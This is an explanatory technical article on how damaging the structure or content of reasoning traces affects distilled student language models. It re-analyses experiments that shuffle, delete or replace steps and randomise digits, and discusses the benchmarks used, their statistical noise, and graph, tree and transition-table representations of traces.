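# How damage to the structure of reasoning traces affects distilled models

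## How a model learns to reason from another model's traces

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out lengthy working before they answer. Everything the model writes between the question and the final answer is called the reasoning trace. Distillation trains a second model, the student, to reproduce traces written by the first, the teacher. The student is usually smaller than the teacher, and after training it can solve many problems it could not solve before.

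Distillation works well enough that some companies try to prevent it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that providers of commercial reasoning models often publish only a summary of each trace, or nothing, so that competitors cannot train on it. A trace mixes sound deductions, arithmetic, dead ends, checks and phrases such as "wait", all in a particular order, and it is not obvious which of these the student learns from. Researchers investigate this by deliberately damaging traces, for instance by shuffling or deleting steps, and measuring how much worse the student does.

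### The procedure

Researchers usually collect problems whose answers a program can check, have the teacher write one or more traces for each, discard the traces that end in a wrong answer, and fine-tune the student on the rest. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a small new dataset.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) followed this recipe with hard competition problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and programming problems from two others. One of their teachers was QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared each mathematical answer with the reference solution, ran each program, and kept 12,000 correct mathematics traces and 5,000 correct coding traces. Their student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was the same size as QwQ-32B-Preview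 but did not write long traces by default.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did the same on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens, or several thousand words, each. Fine-tuning on this set, with no further training, produced a 32-billion-parameter student that solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained a model of that size by large-scale reinforcement learning instead, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for right answers. That took more computation, and the model solved 47.0 per cent.

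Filtering for correct answers helps less than one might expect. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), an early study of the method, compared this filter with a stricter one in which people also checked the reasoning. Students trained on the more strictly filtered data did 5 to 11 per cent worse, apparently because fewer examples remained. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and cut them to 31,600 in various ways. Students averaged 41.6 across eight tests when the answers were cut at random, and 40.0 when they were cut based on another model's verification. These results make it hard to believe that correct answers are the main thing a student learns.

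### The loss and what follows from it

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters so that the teacher's text becomes more probable. Write q for the question and y for the teacher's output, which consists of the trace followed by the final answer and has T tokens. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | q, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote at position t, given the question and the teacher's text up to that point. The position adds about 0.01 to the sum if the student gives that token a probability of 0.99, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. Ding and colleagues derive the gradient (the direction and size of the correction that each token causes) and show that it shrinks towards zero as the student's probability for the token approaches 1, so the student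 learns very little from tokens it already expects.

The student learns each token as a continuation of the text before it, which is the part of the formula to the right of the bar. Suppose the teacher tries a value, gets a negative number where it needs a positive one, and writes "wait, that doesn't work". The student learns to write a retraction after a failed test. If someone moves that sentence, unchanged, to the top of the trace, the student learns to begin with a retraction, before there is anything to retract.

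The loss trains the student to reproduce false equations in the teacher's trace just as much as true ones, because it does not measure correctness. It is also averaged over tokens, so in a trace of 6,100 tokens, a ten-token final answer supplies less than 0.2% of the terms. An experimenter who damages the trace but keeps the answer therefore changes nearly everything the student trains on.

During training, the student predicts each token from text the teacher wrote, but when it later works on a new problem, it predicts from text it wrote itself. That text may contain mistakes, so the student has to be able to continue sensibly after making them.

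### The tests

Six benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, recur in this research:

- MATH-500 has 500 competition problems drawn at random from a larger collection called MATH, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty.
- AIME 2024 has the 30 problems of that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Every answer is a whole number, so marking is automatic.
- AMC 2023 has 40 problems from the easier competition whose best performers go on to the AIME.
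- OlympiadBench has 8,476 olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics. Researchers often use a part of it, such as the 675 English text-only mathematics problems in *AlphaOne* (2025).
- LiveCodeBench collects competitive programming problems with their release dates. As *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) points out, the dates allow testers to use only problems newer than a model's training data.
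- GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *SOD* (2026) gives human accuracy as about 65 per cent for experts in the field and 34 per cent for non-experts, with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

Most of these benchmarks are too easy for the leading models of 2026. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reports that such models score close to 100 per cent on AIME problems, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MATH-500 score. The benchmarks are still hard for small open student models. DeepSeek's smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 per cent of AIME 2024, so a better or worse training set could noticeably change its score.

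The small competition sets are noisy, though. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that governs sampling. They found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the worst instability on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a gap of one or two problems in a single run is almost no evidence of a real difference between models. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

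### Short solutions and long traces

Student models could also train on ordinary worked solutions, like those in textbooks, which go straight from the question to the answer. A long trace also includes the failed attempts, doubts, checks and changes of approach that these solutions leave out. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason for not relying on solutions written by people, which often omit explicit reflection and verification.

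Li, Cao and colleagues print an example of each. The problem is to find how many integers n make the square root of (log n² − (log n)²) / (log n − 3) a real number, with logarithms to base 10. The short solution assumes that the denominator must be positive, so n must exceed 1,000. It then finds that the numerator requires n to be between 1 and 100. These conditions contradict each other, but the solution drops the first and answers 100. The long trace sets x = log n, factors the fraction into x(2 − x)/(x − 3), and tests the sign in each interval. It tries n = 10, gets −1/2 and rules that interval out. It rechecks the endpoints several times, finds that n = 1 and every integer from 100 to 999 work, and correctly answers 901.

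They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and, separately, on short solutions from NuminaMath. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| Test | Before training | After short solutions | After long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8 | 70.4 | 89.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 47.6 | 36.4 | 58.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 40.0 |

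On AIME 2024, the student solved 5 of 30 problems before training, 4 after training on the short solutions, and 12 after training on the long traces. The drop from 5 to 4 could easily be chance. But after the short solutions the student also solved 72 fewer of the 500 problems on MATH-500, and its score fell on all four tests. The length of the student's output changed to match its training data. On AIME problems it averaged 825 tokens before training, 687 after the short solutions, and 15,902 after the long traces.

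The short solutions in this comparison differed from the long ones in source as well as length. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the style of the reasoning. It used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models as teachers, one writing long traces and the other short ones for the same 7,500 problems. Averaged over five mathematics tests, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 13.7 points higher when trained on long traces than on short ones. The advantage fell to 1.7 points at 7 billion parameters, and long traces did worse than short ones by 3.1 points at 3 billion and 7.1 points at 1.5 billion. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller deficit, which led the researchers to suspect that small general models lack the background knowledge to follow long traces.

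Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Through the Valley* that very small students, with 3 billion parameters or fewer, could lose up to 75 per cent of their original performance after training on 8,000 long traces.

Length alone does not explain the benefit either. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), researchers sampled ten long traces for each of 1,000 problems, then trained one 32-billion-parameter student on the shortest of each ten and another on the longest. The student trained on the shortest traces averaged 57.9 on mathematics tests, and the other averaged 56.0. Experiments that both damage and shorten traces therefore need careful interpretation, especially when the student is small, because small models may learn more easily from shorter text.

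### Two baselines

Measuring how much a kind of damage lowers a student model's score requires two baselines. The first is the student's score after training on intact traces, and the second is its score before distillation. The difference between these scores is the gain from distillation, and a loss only makes sense in proportion to that gain.

In the experiments where Li, Cao and colleagues corrupt their traces, the undistilled student averages 54.2 over the four mathematics tests and the student trained on intact traces averages 66.3, a gain of about 12 points. (Their table lists 56.7 for the undistilled student, but the four scores beside it average 54.2.) A student that scored 60.2 after training on damaged traces would have lost half of that gain. A score of 54.2 would mean the training had no benefit, and a lower score would mean it did harm.

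Training on reasoning traces can make a model worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 problems, once from the question alone and once with the correct answer in view and an instruction to arrive at it. They kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned the same model on each set. On MATH-500, the model scored 95.2 before training, 95.1 after training on the first set and 78.9 after training on the second. The second set therefore damaged an ability the model already had, and filtering for correct answers did not prevent this.

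A loss can also look larger or smaller depending on whether researchers report it in points or per cent. A loss in points is the difference between two accuracies, and a loss in per cent is that difference divided by the first accuracy. When Ding and colleagues rewrote traces to make them harder to learn from, their 32-billion-parameter student fell from 54.17 to 46.88 on AIME 2024, a loss of 7.29 points, or 13.5 per cent. Their 1.5-billion-parameter student fell from 15.00 to 8.75, a smaller loss in points (6.25) but a larger one in per cent (42). They give no scores for the undistilled students, so how much of the gain from distillation survived is unknown. Papers also differ in how they use the per cent sign. Li, Cao and colleagues write "3.2% lower" for a fall from 66.3 to 63.1, which is 3.2 points, or 4.8 per cent.

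## What counts as the structure of a reasoning trace

The structure of a reasoning trace is which steps it contains, their order, and how later steps depend on earlier ones. A step is a part of the trace with a single function, such as deriving a result, checking it or starting a new attempt. The content of a step is the claims and numbers in it, including whether they are correct. Surface wording means phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively", which signal a step but contain none of its mathematics.

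Li and colleagues use only two categories, content and structure. Content includes keywords like "wait", the numbers and the final answer. Structure is the way reflection, checking and backtracking connect the steps. Keywords should be a separate category, because a trace can change direction without a keyword to mark the change.

Good structure does not guarantee a correct answer. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes well-organised traces that reach a wrong answer because of a miscalculation or a misread problem, and disorganised ones that reach the right answer by guessing.

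The size of a step also varies between papers. Li and colleagues had a language model start a new step wherever the trace backtracks, checks itself or otherwise breaks off, so one step can run to several paragraphs. *The Molecular Structure of Thought* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits traces at line breaks and full stops. Shuffling large steps keeps the sentences within each step in order, while shuffling individual sentences destroys that order as well.

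### A worked trace

Take the problem of finding the smallest positive n that is divisible by 3 and for which n + 1 is divisible by 5. A model might write:

1. n must be a multiple of 3, and n + 1 must be a multiple of 5.
2. Try n = 4, since 4 + 1 = 5.
3. Wait, 4 is not a multiple of 3.
4. List the multiples of 3: 3, 6, 9.
5. Add one to each to get 4, 7, 10. The 10 works.
6. So n = 9. Check: 9 = 3 × 3 and 9 + 1 = 2 × 5.

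In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), a step depends on an earlier one if it uses that step's conclusion as a premise. Step 2 uses the second condition from step 1. Step 3 uses the first condition and the guess from step 2. Step 4 uses the first condition, and step 5 uses the second condition and the list from step 4. Step 6 uses the result of step 5 and, for its check, the conditions from step 1. There are therefore eight direct links. Step 6 relies on the list from step 4 only through step 5, so that link is indirect and does not count.

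*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) uses a stricter test, which keeps a link only if the step could not be derived from the original problem and the other listed steps alone. Both conditions are already in the problem, so this test removes all five links from step 1 and leaves three links.

Neither test links step 3 to step 4, because listing the multiples of 3 does not require knowing that 4 failed. But the trace changes method because of that failure. A student trained on this trace gets an example of a new approach following a failed one, and a map of premises alone would omit that connection.

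### Eight kinds of damage

Each row of this table starts again from the intact trace.

| Damage | Result | What it breaks | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some digits randomised | Step 5 reads "4, 2, 10" | The arithmetic in step 5 | All six steps, their order and the route to 9 |
| "Wait" removed | Step 3 reads "4 is not a multiple of 3" | Surface wording | Everything else |
| Step 2 deleted | Step 3 rejects a guess that nobody made | The presence of step 2 and its links | The other five steps and the route to 9 |
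| Steps shuffled | The order is 3, 5, 1, 6, 2, 4 | The order, and four of the eight links | Every sentence, and the subject |
| Geometry step inserted | Step 4 reads "The base angles are equal" | The links to and from step 4 | The other five steps and the approximate length |
| Conclusion moved first | The order is 6, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Step 6's links to steps 1 and 5 | Every sentence, and the order of steps 1 to 5 |
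| Summary | "Adding one to the multiples of 3 shows that n = 9" | The failed guess, its rejection and the check | The successful method and the answer |
| Trace from another problem | A search for a multiple of 4 that is one less than a multiple of 7 | The link between the question and the trace | All structure inside the trace |

Deleting steps from a trace changes which steps are present, but it does not always break the dependence between those that remain. If step 3 relies on step 2, deleting only step 2 makes step 3 meaningless, but deleting both can leave a shorter trace that is still coherent. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that cutting failed branches out of a model's partly written traces made its answers more accurate, so the missing steps may even have been a hindrance.

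Insertion can mean replacing existing steps or adding new ones without removing any. Li and colleagues replaced steps with steps from other traces, as in the table, so their "inserted" traces also lost steps. Adding the geometry sentence without removing anything would have left all eight links intact.

Li and colleagues had a model find the sentences that contained keywords such as "wait" and then removed a fraction "of them", which could mean the keywords or the whole sentences. If they removed whole sentences, the example would lose step 3, and the damage would be structural. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by substituting phrases of similar meaning, such as "hold on" for "wait" and "perhaps" for "maybe", so theirs is the cleaner test of surface wording.

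The conclusion is still true when moved to the front, since 9 satisfies both conditions. But nothing before it rules out smaller numbers, and the student model learns to give an answer before searching for one.

A summary can damage a trace more than the one in the table does. *Compress-Distill* (2026) warns that a model shortening a trace may merge two steps that should stay separate, invent an intermediate number, or drop one of several cases. Its procedure verifies the answer before shortening the trace and reattaches it afterwards, so a filter for correct answers would not catch any of these faults.

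### Damaged traces and what the student writes

Damage to the training traces is distinct from a lack of the teacher's structure in the student's own writing, though the two often occur together. After training on shuffled steps, Li and colleagues' student model began more than 92 per cent of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on inserted steps, it sometimes wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

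A student can learn from intact traces and still not reason like its teacher. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared 14 models with human reaction times on six reasoning tasks. The models included DeepSeek-R1, six students distilled from it, and ordinary versions of the students' base models. Reinforcement learning had produced a match with human effort, but the match disappeared in distillation, although the students had learned to write at length. Chen and colleagues found that a student trained on a mixture of intact traces from two teachers reproduced neither teacher's pattern of moves.

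The content of a reasoning trace can get worse while its form stays much the same. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined distillation on medical questions. The number of steps per answer hardly changed, but among steps that proposed or compared diagnoses, the share with factual errors rose from 31.1 to 61.8 per cent.

Conversely, a student trained on damaged traces may still write coherently. Most students can already write a short solution in a sensible order before distillation, and a few scrambled traces among thousands would probably not undo that.

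A low test score alone does not show what went wrong. According to *Compress-Distill*, a student trained on shortened traces may score low because the traces lost a step that the argument needed, or because the student failed to imitate the shortened style. Telling these explanations apart requires inspecting both the training traces and the student's output.

### Lists and dependency graphs

An ordered list is the simplest way to represent a trace, and it is all an experimenter needs to shuffle or delete steps. It does not show which parts of the order matter. The six steps in the example can be arranged in 720 orders, and 10 of these put every premise before the step that uses it. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) makes extra training data by rearranging the steps of a solution without violating any dependence. A random shuffle of the example would keep every dependence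 intact about 1.4 per cent of the time. Even then the result can be odd, as in the order 1, 4, 5, 6, 2, 3, where the value 4 is tried after the answer has been found.

A dependency graph has a point for each step and an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it. Researchers usually have a language model find the arrows. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tries both asking the model for all of a step's premises at once and asking about each pair of steps separately, which would take 15 questions for the example. *DAG-Math* (2025) puts conclusions at the points and the reasoning that connects them on the arrows. It assumes the graph has no loops, so no step depends on its own result.

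Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, allow an arrow to mean either that one step supports another or that the two contradict each other, as steps 2 and 3 do. They define four measures, given here with their values for the eight links of the example:

- Exploration density is the number of links divided by n(n − 1), where n is the number of steps: 8/30, or 0.27.
- The branching ratio is the share of steps with arrows to more than one later step. Only step 1 qualifies, so it is 1/6, or 0.17.
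- The convergence ratio is the share of steps with arrows from more than one earlier step. Steps 3, 5 and 6 qualify, which gives 0.50.
- Linearity is the share of steps with no more than two links in total: 4/6, or 0.67.

In their tests on GPQA-Diamond questions, the first three measures correlated with accuracy at 0.67 or 0.68. Those correlations come from only nine averages, one for each pairing of three models with three prompts. The largest model was the most accurate and had the densest graphs, so the measures may partly reflect which model wrote the trace.

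Other measures lead to the opposite conclusion. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* uses the failed-step fraction, the share of steps in abandoned branches (2/6 in the example). Across ten reasoning models, answers were more likely to be correct when this fraction was lower, and the fraction predicted correctness better than length did.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, studied logic puzzles, where a program can check each claim. They separated the claims that lead to the solution from those that only verify it afterwards. Larger and wider graphs of claims contained a smaller share of correct ones, mainly because harder puzzles produce larger graphs. To remove the effect of size, they also measured how much the reasoning concentrates on a few claims. This measure had almost no correlation with trace length (−0.05) but correlated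 with the share of the graph that supports the solution (0.55).

More branching can accompany better or worse reasoning, depending on whether the comparison is between models, between prompts or between problems of different difficulty. The graphs also contain errors. Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 of the inferences their language model extracted and found 75.5 per cent fully correct, counting an inference as incorrect if it lacked even one premise.

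### Trees

A tree shows where a trace abandons one line of thought and starts another. Jiang and colleagues built a tool called LCoT2Tree that turns a long trace into a tree in five stages:

1. A language model writes a numbered sketch of the successful reasoning, leaving out dead ends and repeated checks.
2. A program cuts the full trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify".
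3. The language model matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch, whose numbers become levels in the tree.
4. It labels each thought by its relation to the one before: continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.
5. A program adds the thoughts to the tree in order. A thought at a deeper level than the latest one goes below it. Otherwise the program returns to the most recent thought one level above the new one and starts a branch there.

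Suppose each step of the example counts as one thought, and the sketch has four levels: state the conditions, choose candidates, test them, conclude. Steps 2, 3 and 4 all concern candidates, so they become three branches below step 1. Steps 5 and 6 continue the third branch. The tree shows the change of approach, which the graph of premises did not. But each point in a tree has only one parent, so the tree cannot show that step 5 depends on both the list and the second condition. It also puts the rejection of 4 beside the guess instead of below it.

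To test whether tree shape helps predict whether a response is correct, Jiang and colleagues collected up to 2,000 responses from each of five reasoning models on each of four benchmarks, half of them correct. They trained one classifier to predict correctness from length alone and another from the tree. For a 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, the length classifier averaged 69.8 per cent accuracy and the tree classifier 75.4 per cent, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The tree classifier's advantage was 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects, but only 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench. Branching may not account for the whole difference, because the trees also included token counts and the tree classifier was a more flexible model.

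They then looked at which parts of the trees predicted wrong answers. Some traces with wrong answers branched too much from a single point, while others ran straight to a late step or skipped several steps. These differences may explain why simple branch counts give conflicting results.

The tool's second stage relies on surface wording, which is a weakness in experiments on damage. "Wait" is the only phrase in the example that is on the tool's list, so the tool would actually split the trace into two thoughts. Removing that word would leave one thought, changing the measured tree even though the trace's structure had stayed the same.

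A tree also does not record every return to an earlier point, so *ReJump* (2025) adds a second layer that lists the order in which the model visits the points of the tree and what it does at each move.

### Transition tables

Lists, graphs and trees describe one trace at a time. A transition table describes a whole set of traces by how often one kind of move follows another. Chen and colleagues argue that this is what a student learns from long traces, and that graphs of single traces do not capture it. They use four kinds of move:

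- Normal operation is routine work, such as direct calculation or restatement.
- Deep reasoning extends the argument with an inference that is not routine.
- Self-reflection questions, checks or revises earlier reasoning.
- Self-exploration tries out a new possibility or branches into another path.

The table gives, for each present move b and next move b′,

P(b′ | b) = (number of times b′ comes directly after b) / (number of times any move comes directly after b).

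In the example, steps 1 and 5 are normal operation, steps 2 and 4 are exploration, and steps 3 and 6 are reflection. No step is deep reasoning because the problem is too easy to need it. Normal operation is followed once by exploration (step 1 to 2) and once by reflection (step 5 to 6), so each of these transitions has a probability of 1/2.

| Present move | Next: normal operation | Next: reflection | Next: exploration |
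|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reflection | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exploration | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

(Chen and colleagues attach the labels to the links between steps, so in their version step 1 has no label.)

Five transitions are too few for a reliable table, so researchers pool thousands of traces. Pairs of moves seem to distinguish long reasoning from other text. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) found that frequent switching between exploring and monitoring progress was one of the clearest differences between a reasoning model's trace and its final write-up.

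A table records only which move follows which in a trace. A trace from another problem can have the same table, and so can a badly scrambled one. If each step keeps its label, the order 1, 6, 2, 5, 4, 3 has the same five transitions as the original, even though the answer now comes second and the rejection of 4 comes last. A matching table is therefore weak evidence that a student model's reasoning is coherent.

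*PRISM* (2026) uses tables that take several previous moves into account. A table based on the last two moves would distinguish these two orders, but larger tables take many more traces to fill. With four kinds of move, a table based on only the last move needs 4 rows, one based on the last two needs 16, and one based on the last three needs 64.

### Two cases that strain the definitions

Randomising the digits in a mathematical trace damages its structure as well as its content, because the steps refer to each other largely through their numbers. With all the digits randomised, the example might read "Try n = 7, since 2 + 9 = 0. Wait, 5 is not a multiple of 8." Every step is still in place, but the 5 no longer refers to the guess, so the dependence between the steps is lost. Li and colleagues list randomised digits as damage to content, even when they replace every digit.

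Randomising only some of the digits preserves part of the relationship between them. If each digit has a 70 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, the 4 in "Wait, 4 is not a multiple of 3" still matches the guess at the start of step 2 about 18 per cent of the time, while any other particular digit appears there about 9 per cent of the time. Over thousands of traces, the student can still learn that the second number tends to match the first. When every digit is random, all ten possibilities are equally likely, so the student has no such pattern to learn. This may be why Li and colleagues' student model kept most of its gain with 70 per cent of the digits corrupted but could solve almost nothing with all of them corrupted.

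Deleting every step is hard to classify. Li and colleagues count it as structural damage, but an empty trace has no order or dependence between steps left to break. Their training examples also contained a separate solution section with its own step-by-step explanation, which they did not alter, so full deletion leaves an ordinary worked solution. This tests whether a student model needs a trace at all, but the result also reflects the shorter training text.

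## Damaged content compared with damaged structure

Li and colleagues published the most direct comparison of the two kinds of damage in February 2025. They prepared 17 damaged versions of one training set, some with altered content and some with altered structure, and trained a fresh copy of the same student on each. Heavy damage to structure removed most or all of the student's gain from distillation, while moderate damage to content removed much less. The paper's subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!", makes a stronger claim than these scores support.

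### The experiment

The experiments started from the 4,618 correct QwQ-32B-Preview traces described earlier and again used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the student. Each training example contained a trace followed by a solution section with a tidy explanation and the answer.

Li and colleagues damaged the content in three ways. They swapped the traces for an equal number that ended in wrong answers, replaced a share of the digits with random ones, or removed phrases such as "Wait" and "Hmm", which GPT-4o-mini identified. For the structural damage, they had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct divide each trace into steps. They then shuffled 33, 67 or 100 per cent of the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other correct traces (which they call insertion). They left the solution section alone, so even the examples with completely shuffled steps ended with a correct worked solution.

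The table gives each student's average over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. A share above 100% means the student scored lower than before distillation.

| Training traces | Average score | Loss in points | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 66.3 | 0 | 0% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 | 3.2 | 27% |
| 20% of digits random | 64.5 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 2.1 | 17% |
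| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 4.3 | 36% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | 63.6 | over 500% |
| 20% of keywords removed | 62.3 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 50% of keywords removed | 65.9 | 0.4 | 3% |
| All keywords removed | 63.0 | 3.3 | 28% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 9.1 | 75% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 10.2 | 84% |
| 33% of steps deleted | 62.3 | 4.0 | 33% |
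| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | 12.8 | 105% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 16.8 | 138% |
| 33% of steps replaced | 63.7 | 2.6 | 22% |
| 67% of steps replaced | 52.0 | 14.3 | 118% |
| All steps replaced | 44.5 | 21.8 | 179% |
| No distillation | 54.2 | 12.1 | 100% |

The last row uses the corrected average for the undistilled student, 54.2, instead of the misprinted 56.7. With the corrected average, the student trained on fully shuffled steps (56.1) kept about a sixth of the gain from distillation, whereas the misprint makes it seem to have lost the whole gain.

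That remaining sixth of the gain comes from very few problems. The shuffled student solved two more problems than the undistilled one on AIME and one more on AMC. On the two larger tests, it scored slightly higher on OlympiadBench (49.1 against 47.6) but lower on MATH-500 (81.8 against 84.8), so its average over the two was slightly lower (65.5 against 66.2). Full shuffling may therefore have removed the entire gain.

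### What the damaged students wrote

Students trained on damaged structure still picked up the teacher's style. Li and colleagues report that a student trained on traces with 67 per cent of the steps removed used 45 times as many reasoning keywords as the undistilled student. That ratio is hard to interpret because the undistilled student used at most about one keyword per hundred answers. In absolute terms, the student averaged 20 keywords per answer on MATH-500 and 90 on AIME, compared with 32 and 143 for the student trained on intact traces. It had learned about 63 per cent of the teacher-like wording, but its accuracy, which averaged 53.5, had not improved.

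Shuffling, by contrast, made responses longer. The student trained on fully shuffled traces wrote about 18,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 13,000 for the intact student, and used more keywords. (The paper also gives a figure of 15,902 tokens for the intact student, so these lengths are approximate.) It opened more than 92 per cent of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" and referred to calculations and cases that it had never introduced.

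The student trained on intact traces wrote nearly four times as many tokens on AIME as on MATH-500, because harder problems took more work. The student trained on fully replaced steps wrote between 5,100 and 5,400 tokens on every test. It had apparently learned to produce a typical amount of reasoning and then stop, whatever the problem.

The student nevertheless solved 77 per cent of MATH-500. This is probably because the solution sections were left untouched, so the student could write an incoherent trace and then solve an easy problem from scratch in the solution. On AIME, where a short solution is rarely enough, it solved 3 of 30. If some correct answers did come from the solution sections this way, the scores understate how badly the damage affected the traces.

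### How much of the difference is noise

Li and colleagues illustrate their claim with AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. The student trained on intact traces solved 12, the one trained on traces with 67 per cent of the steps shuffled solved 8, and the one trained on traces with half the digits randomised solved 11. Shuffling lowered the score by 13.3 points, and randomising digits lowered it by 3.3.

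The standard error of a score, the typical size of its chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of problems solved and n is the number of problems. For a score of 40 per cent on 30 problems, it is about 9 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 12 points if the scores were independent. Here it is somewhat smaller, because both students faced the same problems. But even in the clearest case, where the shuffled student lost four problems and gained none, all four changes would go the same way by chance alone one time in eight.

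The average over four tests is steadier. Taking OlympiadBench as 675 problems, the intact student's standard errors are 1.4 points on MATH-500, 8.9 on AIME, 6.6 on AMC and 1.9 on OlympiadBench. The standard error of the average is then

¼ · √(1.4² + 8.9² + 6.6² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.8 points,

and a difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4 points. AIME and AMC contribute 96 per cent of the variance despite having only 70 of the 1,245 problems.

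By this measure, wrong answers, missing keywords and partly random digits each lower the score by about one standard error or less, so their effects are hard to tell from zero. The same is true of damage to a third of the steps, which lowers the score by 2.6 to 4.0 points. Damage to 67 per cent of the steps or more lowers it by 2.3 to 5.4 standard errors, which is hard to explain by chance.

The scores in the table appear noisy, since removing 20 per cent of the keywords seems to lower the average by 4.0 points, and removing 50 per cent by only 0.4. Li and colleagues also trained the same student on larger sets of intact QwQ traces, and it averaged 64.0 with 7,000 traces and 62.0 with 17,000. The larger set included coding problems, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the baseline of 66.3 was somewhat high by chance. Every student trained on damaged content, except the one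 trained on entirely random digits, scored between 62.0 and 66.3, the range of the three students trained on intact traces. A lower baseline would reduce all the losses by the same amount, and the large losses from damaged structure would still be large.

The comparison is more precise without the two small tests. On MATH-500 and OlympiadBench together, the difference between two students has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Training on wrong answers lowered scores by 1.5 points, which is within the noise. But removing all the keywords and randomising 70 per cent of the digits each lowered scores by about 3.5 points, which is roughly two standard errors and nearly half of what the student gained from distillation on those tests. The claim that content has "minimal impact" is therefore too strong. Full shuffling, deletion and replacement lowered scores on the same two tests by 8 to 15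 points, or five to nine standard errors.

These calculations cover only chance variation in the test. Retraining the same student model on the same data would add further variation, which can't be estimated from one run. The peer-reviewed version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), mentions only "a single run" of training.

### Why random digits are harmless and then ruinous

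The student trained on traces with every digit randomised solved 5.4 per cent of MATH-500, one AMC problem and no AIME problems, by far the largest loss in the experiment. Li and colleagues count this as damage to content, but fully random digits also break the links between steps, as explained in the previous section.

The final answers probably matter too. Li and colleagues say they left the solution section intact when they damaged the steps, but for the digit experiment they say only that they replaced digits in the samples. If they also replaced digits in the solutions, the student learned to give random answers. The scores suggest this happened, since the student trained on correct solutions with every step replaced still averaged 44.5.

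The small loss at 70 per cent fits the earlier point that partly random digits leave a pattern to learn. The correct digit still appears 37 per cent of the time (30 per cent untouched and 7 per cent restored by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 7 per cent of the time. A student model that writes the most likely digit will therefore usually be right.

The 70 per cent result therefore shows that students can learn correct arithmetic from noisy examples, but not that they can do without it.

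Whether damaging structure does more harm than damaging content depends on how much is damaged. Randomising 70 per cent of the digits left an average score of 62.0, while damaging 67 per cent of the steps left 52.0 to 57.2, which fits the claim that structure matters more. At 100 per cent the order reverses, with averages of 2.7 for digits and 44.5 to 56.1 for steps. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because a digit is one character and a step can run to several paragraphs.

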